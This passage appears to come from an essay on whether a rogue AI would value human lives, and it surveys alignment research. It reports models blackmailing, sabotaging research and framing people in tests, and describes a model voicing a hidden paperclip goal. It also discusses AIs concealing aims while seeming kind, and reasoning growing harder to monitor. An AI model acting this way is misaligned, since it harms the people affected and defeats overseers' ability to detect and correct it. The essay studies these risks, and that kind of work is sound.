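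The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, which looks more like a guess about what North Korea would do than a fixed attitude to human life. Payne's models were playing roles too, since his instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable. Both studies suggest that a model's restraint depends heavily on the role it is playing, but neither shows what a model would do in pursuit of its own goals.

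### Teaching restraint

Developers can try to teach a model more restraint than it picks up from human writing. Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, and it behaved badly 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an AI behaved well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

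The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on these worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that resembled the tests, and the model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. In another experiment, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail.

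These results are some of the best evidence against assuming indifference. Practice at giving advice changed what the model did when its own survival was at stake, which should not have happened if it had only learned to avoid a particular trap. The improvement also lasted through further reinforcement learning. However, the tasks in that training were meant to make the model harmless, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement would last through heavy training that rewards only results.

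OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about badly behaved AIs made it behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear once the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents described good or bad AIs. The two companies used different models and documents, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest that Anthropic's success may depend on details that nobody fully understands.

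Lindsey, who leads work at Anthropic on the inner workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people in tests after Anthropic trained it on similar dilemmas, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. They also say they cannot rule out situations in which Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action. Nobody can safely rehearse a model seizing power over humanity, which would be about as different from its training as any situation could be.

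### Erratic and malicious characters

Both sides of the dispute usually imagine a calculating AI and disagree about whether human lives count in its calculations. But Levin expects that a rogue AI might be irrational or openly malicious, and one theory of how language models work would explain why.

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) compare a language model to an author. To predict human writing, the model has to learn to simulate many kinds of characters, including real people, fictional villains and science-fiction robots. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant that users talk to. On this view, whether an AI cares about human lives depends mostly on which character it is playing.

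The theory explains why a model trained to write insecure computer code began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though nothing in its training mentioned either. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is more likely than most people to be malicious, so a malicious character fit the training examples better. When researchers changed the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the model wrote the same code without becoming malicious, because a harmless assistant would also do as it was asked.

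Some of the characters that AI systems play seem to come from stories about AI. Marks and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 continue a thought that began with a warning to itself not to reveal its secret goal. Claude wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the standard example of an AI's goal in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training gave Claude any such goal. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about how AIs in stories behave. In a related test of sabotage, Claude behaved considerably worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

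Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes this kind of danger seriously in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He suggests an AI might decide humanity deserves extermination for its treatment of animals, or come to believe it is in a video game that it wins by defeating everyone else. He adds that it might develop a personality we would call psychotic or paranoid in a human.

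The resources needed to guard people would matter little to such an AI. If it wanted them dead, it might kill them even if that badly harmed the AI itself, and if it was deluded, it might completely misjudge the resources needed. Some people in history have been like this, such as the leaders of the Rwandan genocide. But we can learn almost nothing from the number of such leaders about how often a model would take on a murderous character, since that depends on its training and the stories it has read. AIs turn on humanity in fiction far more often than governments have exterminated their enemies.

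A lapse of this kind might be brief and affect only one copy of a model among millions. The other copies could then help stop it, which makes an isolated breakdown much less dangerous than lasting hostility. But copies of a model share the same training, so a situation that brought out a malicious character in one might bring it out in many at once.

Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an AI's behaviour the assistant character explains. The model may do nothing except simulate that character, in which case making the character kind would do much to make the AI safe. Or the model may have aims of its own and play the assistant only because that serves them. Such a model could be as indifferent to human lives as Soares fears while appearing to care about everyone it talks to. Reading what a model writes as it reasons is one way to look for hidden aims, but Lindsey reports that this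 is becoming less reliable, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.
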